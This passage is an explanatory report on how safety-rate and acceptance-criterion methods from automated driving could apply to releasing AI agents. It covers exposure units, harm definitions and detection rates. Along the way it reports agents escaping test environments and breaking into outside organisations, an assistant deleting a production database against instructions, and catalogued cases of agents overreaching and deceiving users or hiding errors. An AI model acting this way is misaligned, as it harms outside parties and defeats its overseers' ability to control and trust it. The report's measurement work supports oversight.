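# Exposure units, human baselines and residual-risk targets for releasing AI agents

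## How automated driving turns safety into a rate and a target

Under a quantitative release criterion, a developer may put a system into public use only if the harm it causes stays below a stated rate. Railway and aviation engineers have long used such rules, and over the past decade carmakers and regulators have adapted them to automated driving. Whether a similar rule could govern the release of AI agents is a newer question. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing its own sequence of actions through software tools. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices may open an email, read the attachment, look up the supplier in a database and submit a bank transfer without a person choosing the steps.

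A robotaxi operator such as Waymo can report injuries per million miles, and anyone can compare that figure with one for human drivers. The developer of the invoice agent may know exactly how many payments went to the wrong account last month but still has to choose an exposure unit. The errors could be counted per payment, per database query, per hour of running or per euro transferred. Each unit gives a different rate, and for most of them nobody has measured how human clerks perform. Driving has gone furthest in settling these choices, so its vocabulary is a good starting point.

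### Rates, criteria and targets

A safety rate divides the number of harm events by exposure. Harm events are occurrences that meet a written definition of harm, and exposure is the amount of activity during which harm could have occurred. If a fleet drives 2 million km and has three crashes that injure someone, its rate is 1.5 injury crashes per million km. If the fleet averages 40 km/h, it has driven for 50,000 hours, and its rate is 60 injury crashes per million hours. Readers need to know the unit to interpret either number.

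Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. It combines how often harm occurs with how bad the harm is, so engineers usually state it for a given severity. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) gives the example of the probability of a fatality or serious injury per hour of driving. Residual risk never reaches zero for a car in traffic, so somebody has to choose a level to tolerate, called the acceptance criterion. The validation target is the amount and result of testing that a developer accepts as showing that the system meets this criterion, such as a given number of kilometres without a fatal crash.

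ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works exactly as built but misses a pedestrian because of glare or fog. Malfunctions, such as an overheated control unit, fall under ISO 26262. Engineers can often start from known component failure rates when assessing malfunctions, but there are no comparable rates for the ways a working perception system misreads a street, so the developer has to argue from observed behaviour. Under ISO 21448, the developer first states an acceptance criterion for the risk and then derives validation targets from it. This order guards against driving as far as the budget allows and then declaring that distance sufficient.

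The same sequence is now law in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them to evaluate residual risk. Manufacturers must consider accident data where they exist, data on competently and carefully driven manual vehicles, and the state of the art. Op den Camp and colleagues call it a common misconception that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together cover the safety of an automated vehicle, since a car can conform to both and still respond badly in some situation on the road.

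### Four ways to choose the acceptance criterion

ISO 21448 leaves the level of the criterion to the developer, who can draw on several older principles. The one most closely tied to automated driving is positive risk balance, the requirement that an automated system cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. It comes from an ethics commission that the German transport ministry set up in 2016. In its 2017 report, the commission held that licensing is unjustifiable unless the technology promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, explained in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that an automated car may do slightly worse than a person in some situations, as long as it causes less harm overall.

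GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. It is closely related to positive risk balance but doesn't require an improvement. Burton points to a weakness in applying GAMAB to cars: one can argue that an automated driving system is a fundamentally new technology that replaces no earlier system, in which case GAMAB provides no benchmark.

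Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), the benchmark for a new technical system is the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15, rather than a predecessor system. The new system may add only a small amount to that rate. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts the rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. The usual allowance for one system is a twentieth of that, 10⁻⁵ per person per year, on the assumption that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems. Converting this to a limit per hour requires an assumption about use. For a passenger who rides one hour a day, the limit is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. For one who rides ten minutes a day, it is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, six times as high.

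The fourth principle, ALARP, stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and sets no numerical target. A developer satisfies it by showing that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than the benefit justifies. The judgement rests partly on calculation and partly on accepted engineering practice.

These principles can lead to different conclusions about the same car. Burton's University of York post gives the example of an automated car that is unusually likely to misclassify highway construction workers and hit them. Most kilometres of motorway have no construction workers on them, so the defect barely changes the fleet's total crash rate, and the car could still show a positive risk balance. Burton expects that neither a court nor the public would tolerate it. The reason, under ALARP, is that the developer had a duty to remove the defect if a more rigorous development process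 could have done so at reasonable cost, whatever the average risk. The German commission did not rely on the average alone either, since it also called for proactive driving and for avoiding accidents as far as practically possible. In practice, a comparative principle sets the maximum acceptable risk, and ALARP determines how much further the developer must reduce it.

### From a crash rate to test kilometres

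A worked case shows what a comparative criterion costs to demonstrate. Take a system that drives passenger cars on German motorways, and count fatal collisions. Dividing the distance that passenger cars cover on those motorways by the number of fatal collisions involving them gives somewhere between 591 million and 782 million km per fatal collision, depending on the year. With 700 million km as a round value, the human rate is

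λ_H = 1 / (7 × 10⁸ km) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ fatal collisions per km.

The developer next sets the acceptance criterion. Under GAMAB, it could adopt λ_H. Positive risk balance requires a lower rate, and the scatter in the data is a practical reason for a margin too. A company that took its baseline from the worst of those years would face a requirement about a quarter weaker than one that took it from the best, for an identical product. Averaging over five years reduces the effect of the choice of year. The developer can then set the required distance between collisions two standard deviations above the average, with a further factor for the uncertainty in its own sensors and simulations. If k is the whole margin, the criterion is λ_A = λ_H / k.

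Then comes the validation target. If fatal collisions occur independently and at a constant rate λ_A, the chance of driving a distance D without one is e^(−λ_A·D). The developer wants D to be long enough that a system no better than the criterion would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving e^(−λ_A·D) = 0.05 gives

D = ln(20) / λ_A ≈ 3 / λ_A.

With no margin (k = 1), this comes to 2.1 billion km without a fatal collision. With k = 2, it is 4.2 billion km. A hundred test cars driving at 100 km/h day and night would cover about 88 million km a year, so they would need 24 years to drive 2.1 billion km and 48 years to drive 4.2 billion km.

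Burton cites studies that reach the same order of magnitude, hundreds of millions or even billions of kilometres, and adds that every adaptation of the system would require repeating the tests. Strictly speaking, a software update in year 23 would restart the count. Burton concludes that accident-free kilometres alone are an unsuitable basis for a release decision, and the arithmetic supports this, at least where the harm event is a death. Injuries and minor collisions are far more frequent, so estimating their rates takes correspondingly less driving, but the developer must then argue that a low rate of minor collisions implies a low rate of fatal ones.

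The other approach is to break the rate into parts. Op den Camp and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO treat a drive as a continuous sequence of scenarios, such as another car cutting in ahead. For each category of scenario, they estimate how often it occurs on real roads and use simulation to estimate how much harm the automated car would cause in it. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that category. Adding up the risks from all categories gives an upper bound on the total, because scenarios can overlap and some risk may be counted twice.

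TNO identified 6,316 cut-ins in a little over 110,000 km of European highway driving, or about one every 17 km. At that frequency, 700 million km contain some 40 million cut-ins. Even if the whole allowance from the motorway example went to cut-ins, the car could have only one fatal collision in 40 million of them, which is still an extreme demand. But a simulator can concentrate on cut-ins, skip the empty road between them, and draw the gap and closing speed from measured distributions.

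The result now depends on the quality of those distributions and of the simulator. The German part of TNO's comparison contained only 161 cut-ins from 2,500 km, too few to support firm conclusions about how German and Dutch drivers differ. Fatal cases lie in the tails of such distributions, where data are scarcest. Op den Camp and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the result's uncertainty as well.

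### What regulators require in 2026

Among the major regulators discussed here, only the European Union gives a number in its text. A footnote in an annex to the European Commission's 2022 regulation gives, "for instance", an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10-7 fatalities per hour of operation" that "could be considered" for bringing automated vehicles to market in comparable transport services and situations. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk, so it is wrong to describe 10⁻⁷ as the EU's legal limit for automated cars. The binding part is the regulation's definition of unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This comparison is very close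 to GAMAB.

One fatality per 10 million hours is a plausible order of magnitude, since the German motorway baseline is one fatal collision per 7 million hours, assuming a speed of 100 km/h. The two rates are not strictly comparable because one counts deaths and the other fatal collisions, and the vehicles and roads differ.

The indicative rate is hard to check in use. The EU has limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours in a year, they would accumulate 4.5 million hours, and the expected number of deaths at exactly the indicative rate would be 0.45. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have about a 40% chance of no deaths that year. At that scale, manufacturers can use the rate to guide design, but a year of fatality counts could hardly show that one of them had missed it.

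In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the cap for that use. It did not change the footnote. The Commission chose a more traditional method for parking, with a speed limit of 30 km/h and a list of test scenarios, including an object near the top or bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Such tests are feasible because driving at low speed in a car park involves a small range of situations, but they do not produce a rate of harm.

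The United Nations rules of June 2026 rely even less on numbers. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted the first global framework for automated driving on 24 June. The framework has two parts because countries approve cars in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 serves countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

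Neither part bound any manufacturer at the start of December 2026. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected entry into force within roughly a month. But the United Nations' treaty notification of 30 July (2026) gives the parties six months to object to Regulation No. 185, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to begin its own process for incorporating all or part of the text. The law firm Sidley Austin, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States almost certainly will not.

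The draft regulation that a UN working party approved in January requires automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The human standard is a stricter benchmark than the crash statistics in the motorway example, which include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is also harder to measure, because no country keeps separate mileage and accident records for its careful drivers.

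Manufacturers show they meet this level mainly through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk for its intended use. Audits of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of the vehicles after release support the argument. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's lawyers found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft. Its driving requirements are qualitative, such as the requirement that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

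Rates still matter, because a manufacturer who argues that residual risk is reasonable needs an acceptance criterion and evidence that the system meets it. But the manufacturer now sets the number in its own documents, where the rule once set it, and an authority must judge it case by case. Proposed guidance on the competent and careful driver, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also leave the method open. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could model a reference driver or define good driving behaviour directly, and no approach would count as better in advance. Burton had recommended a similar approach in 2020, with statistics supporting top-level qualitative claims about safe driving. This flexibility is useful because the technology's worst failures are too rare to count before release, but it also allows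 two manufacturers to satisfy the same rule with figures that nobody can compare.

### Why kilometres and hours work

These rates and targets require a unit of exposure, but the literature on driving contains little justification for the units it uses. Kilometres and hours have three properties that make them usable. These properties are easy to overlook because cars already had odometers.

Automated cars log the distance they travel, and governments estimate how far people drive, so both rates can be calculated per unit of distance. The human estimate is less precise than it looks, because the last detailed German count of passenger-car mileage on motorways dates from 2014 and analysts extend it to later years using the growth of total motorway traffic. Still, an error of a few per cent in mileage is small compared with the year-to-year variation in fatal collisions.

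Distance and time are also hard to inflate. To add a million kilometres to the denominator, a developer has to drive them, which takes cars, energy and months, and exposes the cars to traffic the whole way. The developer can still lower the rate by choosing easy routes, since quiet motorways in good weather add distance with little danger. The EU rule addresses this by requiring a comparison with manual driving in comparable services and situations. A count of an agent's queries is easier to inflate. If a software change splits each database query into ten, the rate of harm per query falls by nine tenths, although the agent does the same work and the same damage.

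Finally, exposure in driving is roughly proportional to the opportunity for harm. A car that goes twice as far on the same kind of road meets about twice as many merging vehicles and sudden stops. TNO's samples support this for cut-ins, which occurred about once every 16 km in both the Dutch and the German data. The proportion holds only within a type of road. A kilometre in a city centre contains more pedestrians than a kilometre of motorway, and an hour at 130 km/h covers more ground than an hour in a traffic jam, so a careful analyst compares similar driving conditions or weights them by their share of the total. Even though driving data need this correction, successive kilometres on a given road are far more alike than an agent's successive tool calls, one of which may read a file and the next delete it.

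## Which events count as harm

A developer has to decide which harmful events to count in the numerator of a safety rate before choosing the measure of exposure for the denominator. In driving, people broadly agree on what a crash is, because it is physical, it leaves damage, and someone usually notices. An agent can do harm that nobody notices. For example, an agent that processes invoices may send one supplier's bank details to another, pay a bill twice, or report that it has reconciled an account it never opened, which looks the same to the reader as a true report.

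The choice of harm event also determines what counts as an opportunity for harm. An agent can make a wrong payment only when it pays something, but it can leak bank details in any outgoing message, and most messages have nothing to do with payments. A developer who picks the denominator of the harm rate before choosing the harm event may divide by an activity that has little to do with the harm.

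### Failures, violations, near misses and harm

Reports about agents tend to mix four kinds of event. A task failure is work that the agent did not complete correctly, such as an invoice it left unpaid. A rule violation is an action that breaks the agent's instructions or exceeds its permissions, such as opening an off-limits payroll folder, whether or not damage follows. A near miss is an action that would have caused damage without luck or a safeguard, such as a transfer to a fraudster that the bank blocks. Realised harm is damage that someone suffers.

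One episode can belong to several of these categories. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The deletion was both a rule violation and a realised harm.

The count depends heavily on which category of event is used. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises and found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to the institute's incident report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known real-world harm. Counting realised harm therefore gives zero, while counting violations gives 19, or about one for every six attempts. Violations and near misses are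 useful because they are frequent enough to measure, but inferring a rate of harm from them requires the same extrapolation as inferring fatal collisions from minor ones.

Whether an agent completes its task is a poor guide to whether it is safe. After joint tests with its South Korean counterpart, Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) warned that an agent that fails its task may look safe only because it never got far enough to leak anything. An agent can also complete its task but mishandle data along the way.

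### Correct work that breaks a rule

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents complete a task correctly but take a harmful or prohibited step along the way. It gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as checking freight bills or choosing a restaurant, in workspaces full of outdated and contradictory files. Each grading criterion covered either correctness or safety, meaning that the agent had avoided a harmful or prohibited step. In the November 2026 results, 12 models made 53,100 attempts, of which 26,151 met every correctness criterion. Of those, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. In an extended set of results with 19 models, the share was 11.2%, ranging from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

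Success is still some evidence of safety. About 21% of the attempts that missed at least one correctness criterion failed on safety, compared with about one in ten of the correct attempts. But a developer who released an agent based only on its success rate would have overlooked the safety failures among the correct attempts.

These failures are rule violations, and their seriousness varies a lot. On a freight task close to the invoice agent's work, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. A person could still have stopped the payment, so each of these is at worst a near miss. On another task, 422 of 531 runs failed a criterion that required a plan for a child's school pickup, which an answer could fail by never mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues report that an agent can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the public part of the benchmark by saying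 nothing. An idle agent would therefore look unsafe on these criteria but safe in a leak test. This affects the results for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose safety failure rate drops from 20.6% to 15.8% when the analysts leave out attempts that failed every criterion, which they treat as a sign that the agent delivered nothing.

The grader also makes errors. GPT-6.1 Sol judged most of the tasks, and human annotators checked a sample of its verdicts on safety criteria. They confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. Overall, the judge marked about 6% of safety criteria as failed. If the sample is representative, 1,000 verdicts would include 60 fails, of which about 35 are genuine, and 940 passes, of which about 34 should have been fails. The judge's total of 60 failures would be close to the true total of 69, but its list would contain 25 false alarms and miss about half the real cases. The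 sample is too small for these estimates to be precise. Still, a plausible failure rate doesn't show that the judge identified the right events, and anyone who wants to investigate or prevent those events needs an accurate list of them.

### Frequency and severity

Koc and colleagues note that their safe-or-unsafe label does not measure harm. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, do score severity, as part of a scheme that divides an agent's reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics:

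| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and consume similar resources |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change, or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
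| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

For the safety metrics, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for breaches of listed constraints, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. For every task with a violation, the team takes the worst one and weights it at 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1.0 (high). The safety score is

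R_safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where the last term is the average weight among tasks with a violation.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. One makes four low-severity errors and the other makes one high-severity error. Their scores are 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.01 × 1.0, both 0.99. Under this scheme, an agent that mishandles four refunds is rated as safe as one that deletes a customer database. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. A scale that weights the worst outcome only four times as heavily as the mildest cannot represent such a distribution.

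Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average. They also describe aviation certification, which sorts failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and sets a target probability for each, aiming for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. With separate classes, evaluators don't have to decide how many botched refunds are as bad as one lost database.

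The team tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Safety improved more, with the most recent models breaking far fewer rules in simulated airline customer service. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, which is a concern for anyone building an invoice agent. The airline test used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Almost every agent had better safety scores on the clean tasks than on the full set, so some of the apparent violations in the full set probably came from errors in the benchmark.

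### Three incidents or six runs

Benchmark violations happen in simulations, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports harm to real organisations, with both the number of incidents and the number of runs reviewed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then looked for similar incidents in 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. They mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

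The three incidents comprised six runs, because four runs of one exercise hit the same organisation. The rate is 1 in 47,002 runs if incidents are counted, and 1 in 23,501 if every run that did damage is counted. Three organisations were broken into, so counting victims gives the same total as counting incidents. A count of affected machines would be much higher, because code that the model published in one incident ran on 15 real systems.

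Three events also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the exact 95% Poisson interval for an observed count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77 expected events. Dividing by 141,006 gives a rate between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000, a fourteenfold range. Treating the six runs as independent events would give a falsely narrow interval, from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000, because four of them shared an exercise in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. If Anthropic had repeated that exercise ten times as often, it might have recorded 40 harmful runs without learning more about how often such mix-ups arise.

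These rates do not apply to ordinary use. The exercises told the models to break into something, and they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public models, which the company says would have blocked the behaviour. An agent in an accounts department has those safeguards and is not told to attack anyone. It also has real credentials and can move real money, so its typical harms are different, and the 141,006 runs provide no information about them.

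The observed rate of harm also depends on when incidents are discovered. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic knew of none until it started looking on 23 July. It had identified all three by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Until late July, the observed rate was zero in a very large number of runs, which would have looked like excellent evidence of safety. By contrast, a serious road crash seldom goes unnoticed by both the manufacturer and the victim for three months.

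### One event with hundreds of agents

The break-in at Hugging Face raises the counting problem on a larger scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Similarly, road statistics count a motorway pile-up as one collision and also count the people it kills.

For agents, the number of events indicates how often the safeguards fail, and the number of runs or victims per event indicates how far the harm spreads. Harmful runs that cluster in events also make the total more uncertain. Suppose events occur at a rate λ per run, and an event involves S harmful runs. Over n runs, the expected number of harmful runs is λn·E[S], and its variance is λn·E[S²]. Anthropic's three events had sizes 1, 1 and 4, so the mean size is 2 and the mean of the squares is 6. With three events, the estimated variance is 18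 and the standard deviation is about 4.2, compared with 2.4 for six independent events of one run each. If one event can involve 700 agents, that event dominates the total, and the average from a quiet year is almost useless for predicting the next.

Repeated attempts at the same task create smaller clusters. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), agents receive harmless-looking requests that would cross a safety boundary if carried out as given. Each agent attempts each task five times and passes only if no attempt contains a violation, though it may pass by declining the work. An agent with an independent 2% chance of a violation on every attempt would fail nearly 10% of tasks. If its violations instead came from 2% of tasks that it failed on every attempt, it would fail 2% of both attempts and tasks. Publishing both failure rates therefore roughly shows whether an agent's violations are scattered or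 concentrated.

### Counts without a denominator

Most public information about agents' misbehaviour comes as a list of cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Examples in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of a restricted environment and lying to users. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitors or erased the logs.

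The tiers reflect how likely an event is to be counted in the numerator, which a scale of damage leaves out. They don't measure damage, so a concealed error of €10 could rank above an open one of €10 million.

The 44 cases cannot be used to estimate a rate or rank companies. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. The sevenfold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in the public cases mostly reflects how much detail each company published, so a regulator who used it to rank companies on safety would penalise disclosure. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed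 or did not report.

Much larger numbers appeared in September 2026, when the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had spoken of "dozens" only days earlier. Investigators must have searched more widely, counted more loosely, or both, because agents cannot have become a thousand times more harmful in a week. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, so they count as violations or near misses until someone shows that they did. The total number of agent runs is also unknown, so the incident rate is too. Twenty thousand incidents would be 1 in 500 runs if agents had completed 10 million, and 1 in 5 million if they had completed 100 billion.

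News-based catalogues also group separate events together. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, although they had different causes and at least four victims between them. The monitor's label "incident or hazard" also leaves open whether anyone was harmed.

Such lists can still prove that a kind of event happens, which matters a lot when a developer has assumed it can't. Detailed lists also help engineers find causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If a company kept its definition and search effort constant, its counts could at least be compared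 from quarter to quarter.

### Writing down a usable numerator

The developer of the invoice agent can avoid many of these problems by setting the rules before the count starts. The first rules to set are the severity tiers, because the developer will need a separate rate for each. The thresholds below are an illustration, and a hospital or a bank would choose others.

| Tier | Realised harm | Example |
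|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss under €1,000, fully reversible | A supplier returns a small duplicate payment |
| 2 | Loss under €50,000, or a leak of ordinary business data | A customer receives another customer's price list |
| 3 | Loss of €50,000 to €1 million, or a leak of personal data | Employees' bank details reach an outsider |
| 4 | Loss above €1 million, or lasting harm to many people | The agent destroys payment records that have no backup |

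An event that fits two tiers goes into the higher one. Violations and near misses can go into the same tiers, based on the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed, as long as they stay in separate columns.

The event definition then has to be precise enough to settle borderline cases. A wrong payment might be defined as any transfer that leaves the company's account and, because of something the agent did, goes to the wrong payee, is for the wrong amount or repeats an earlier payment, provided someone discovers the error within 180 days. A recommendation to pay, as in the freight task, would not count, but a payment would count even if the supplier returned it. The 180 days matter because a recent month will look safer than an older one until the late discoveries are counted.

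The definition should also include harm caused by misconfiguration. Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of model alignment. That may well be right, but excluding misconfigurations would have reduced the count from three to zero. A crash counts against an automated car even if a mechanic fitted the sensor badly. People release agents together with their configuration, so it makes sense to count their failures the same way.

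When several harms share one underlying cause, the developer can count them as a single event and record the number of runs, payments and victims beside it. If an agent misreads a template and sends 40 payments to an old account overnight, the developer records one event and 40 payments. This rule needs a limit, because a developer could otherwise blame every error on "the model" and never report more than one event. A reasonable limit is to count harm as a new event if the developer already knew about the cause or believed it had fixed it.

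The last step is to estimate the share of events that reviewers detect. If they find c events and detect a share d of all events, the best estimate of the true number is c/d. Auditors can measure d by planting known errors. If they add 50 wrong payments to a test copy of the accounts and the usual review catches 40, d is about 0.8, and 12 real events found become an estimated 15. The uncertainty in d alone, roughly 0.66 to 0.90, gives a range of 13 to 18. Auditors can also estimate the total from two independent reviews of the same records. If one finds 40 events, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

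Both methods assume that real events are no harder to find than the planted ones or the ones both reviewers find. This assumption fails when an agent conceals its errors, because both reviewers will tend to miss the same cases and the estimate of d will be too high. Searching the agent's full record of actions as well as its final reports reduces the problem. A developer with no estimate of d can give only a lower limit on the harm.

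## Actions, turns, tasks and sessions as units of exposure

With the harm events defined, the developer of the invoice agent can choose a unit of exposure. In an illustrative example, the agent runs 10,000 sessions over three months. A session is one continuous run with shared context. In each session the agent pays 20 invoices, and each invoice is a task, meaning one assigned piece of work with a defined end. A clerk sends the invoices in four batches, so each session has four turns. A turn is the model's whole response to one user message. The agent also takes 200 actions per session. An action is a single tool call or other operation on something outside the agent, such as opening an attachment or submitting a transfer. Reviewers find 40 wrong payments, each with a different cause.

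| Unit | Count | Wrong payments per unit | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 10,000 | 0.004 | 250 |
| Turn | 40,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Task (invoice) | 200,000 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| Action | 2,000,000 | 0.00002 | 50,000 |

All four rates are based on the same 40 payments, yet the largest is 200 times the smallest. Under an acceptance criterion of one in 10,000, this agent would pass if the rate were measured per action but fail if it were measured per turn, task or session.

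### Actions

Actions are the easiest unit to log, because every tool call passes through software that can record it. The company that supplies the model can often count them too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, mostly by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably link those calls into sessions, which it could do only for Claude Code, its own programming agent. A provider that wants one rate across thousands of customers may therefore have to count actions, despite the drawbacks.

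One drawback of counting actions is that most have little potential for harm. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In the invoice agent's log, a tenth of the actions are payments, and the rest are reads, searches and notes, which cannot send money by themselves. An average over calls also gives the most weight to agents that make many calls, which Anthropic warns are over-represented in its sample.

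The number of actions also depends on how the agent works. Suppose a new release of the invoice agent opens each attachment page by page, takes 400 actions per session to pay the same 200,000 invoices, and still makes 40 wrong payments. The rate per action falls from 0.00002 to 0.00001, while the rates per invoice and per session do not change. If the acceptance criterion were 0.000015 per action, the old release would fail and the new one would pass. An improved release can also have a higher rate per action. A release that needed only 100 actions per session and made 30 wrong payments would have a rate of 0.00003 per action, 50% higher than the original, even though it made 25% fewer wrong payments.

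Real agents can differ by more than a factor of two in how many steps or tool calls they use on the same tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 100 programming tasks, five times each, and counted steps, or passes through the model's working loop. The median ranged from 33 steps per run for GPT-6 Astra to 166 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and had little relation to the quality of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.3%, with a median of 160 steps, while GPT-6 Astra came second with 63.7% in about a fifth as many. If each of these two models did harm in one run out of 100, GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm per step would be more than four times as high. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), two models each solved 65.1% of one group of tasks, but one averaged 26.2 tool calls per task and the other 62.4.

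A developer can also change the amount of activity without changing the model, by using a different harness, the program that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on the same programming tasks in different harnesses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (word fragments) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. But GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses tested.

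The number of actions in a given run depends on where one action ends and the next begins. *DeployBench* (2026), in which agents install the software behind research papers, measured the same work in several units. Grok-4.20 averaged only 10.4 shell commands per task, but it chained many operations together, for an average of 115.3 sub-commands. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 55.3 commands and 84.5 sub-commands. If both caused equal harm per task, Grok-4.20 would look about five times as dangerous as Gemini-3.1-Pro per command, but Gemini-3.1-Pro would look about a third more dangerous per sub-command. Gemini-3.1-Pro also rarely set time limits for its commands, so many entries in its record showed only that the tool had stopped waiting for a result.

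*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. It describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored. The agent gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 rounds reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. The waiting lowered its error rate from two in about 17 actions to two in 98, so the agent looked safer per action the longer it was stuck.

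A rate per action is still useful when the release, the harness and the type of action stay fixed. A developer can then see which tool is causing errors, or notice that the share of transfers going to the wrong payee has doubled since Monday.

### The unsafe-action rate

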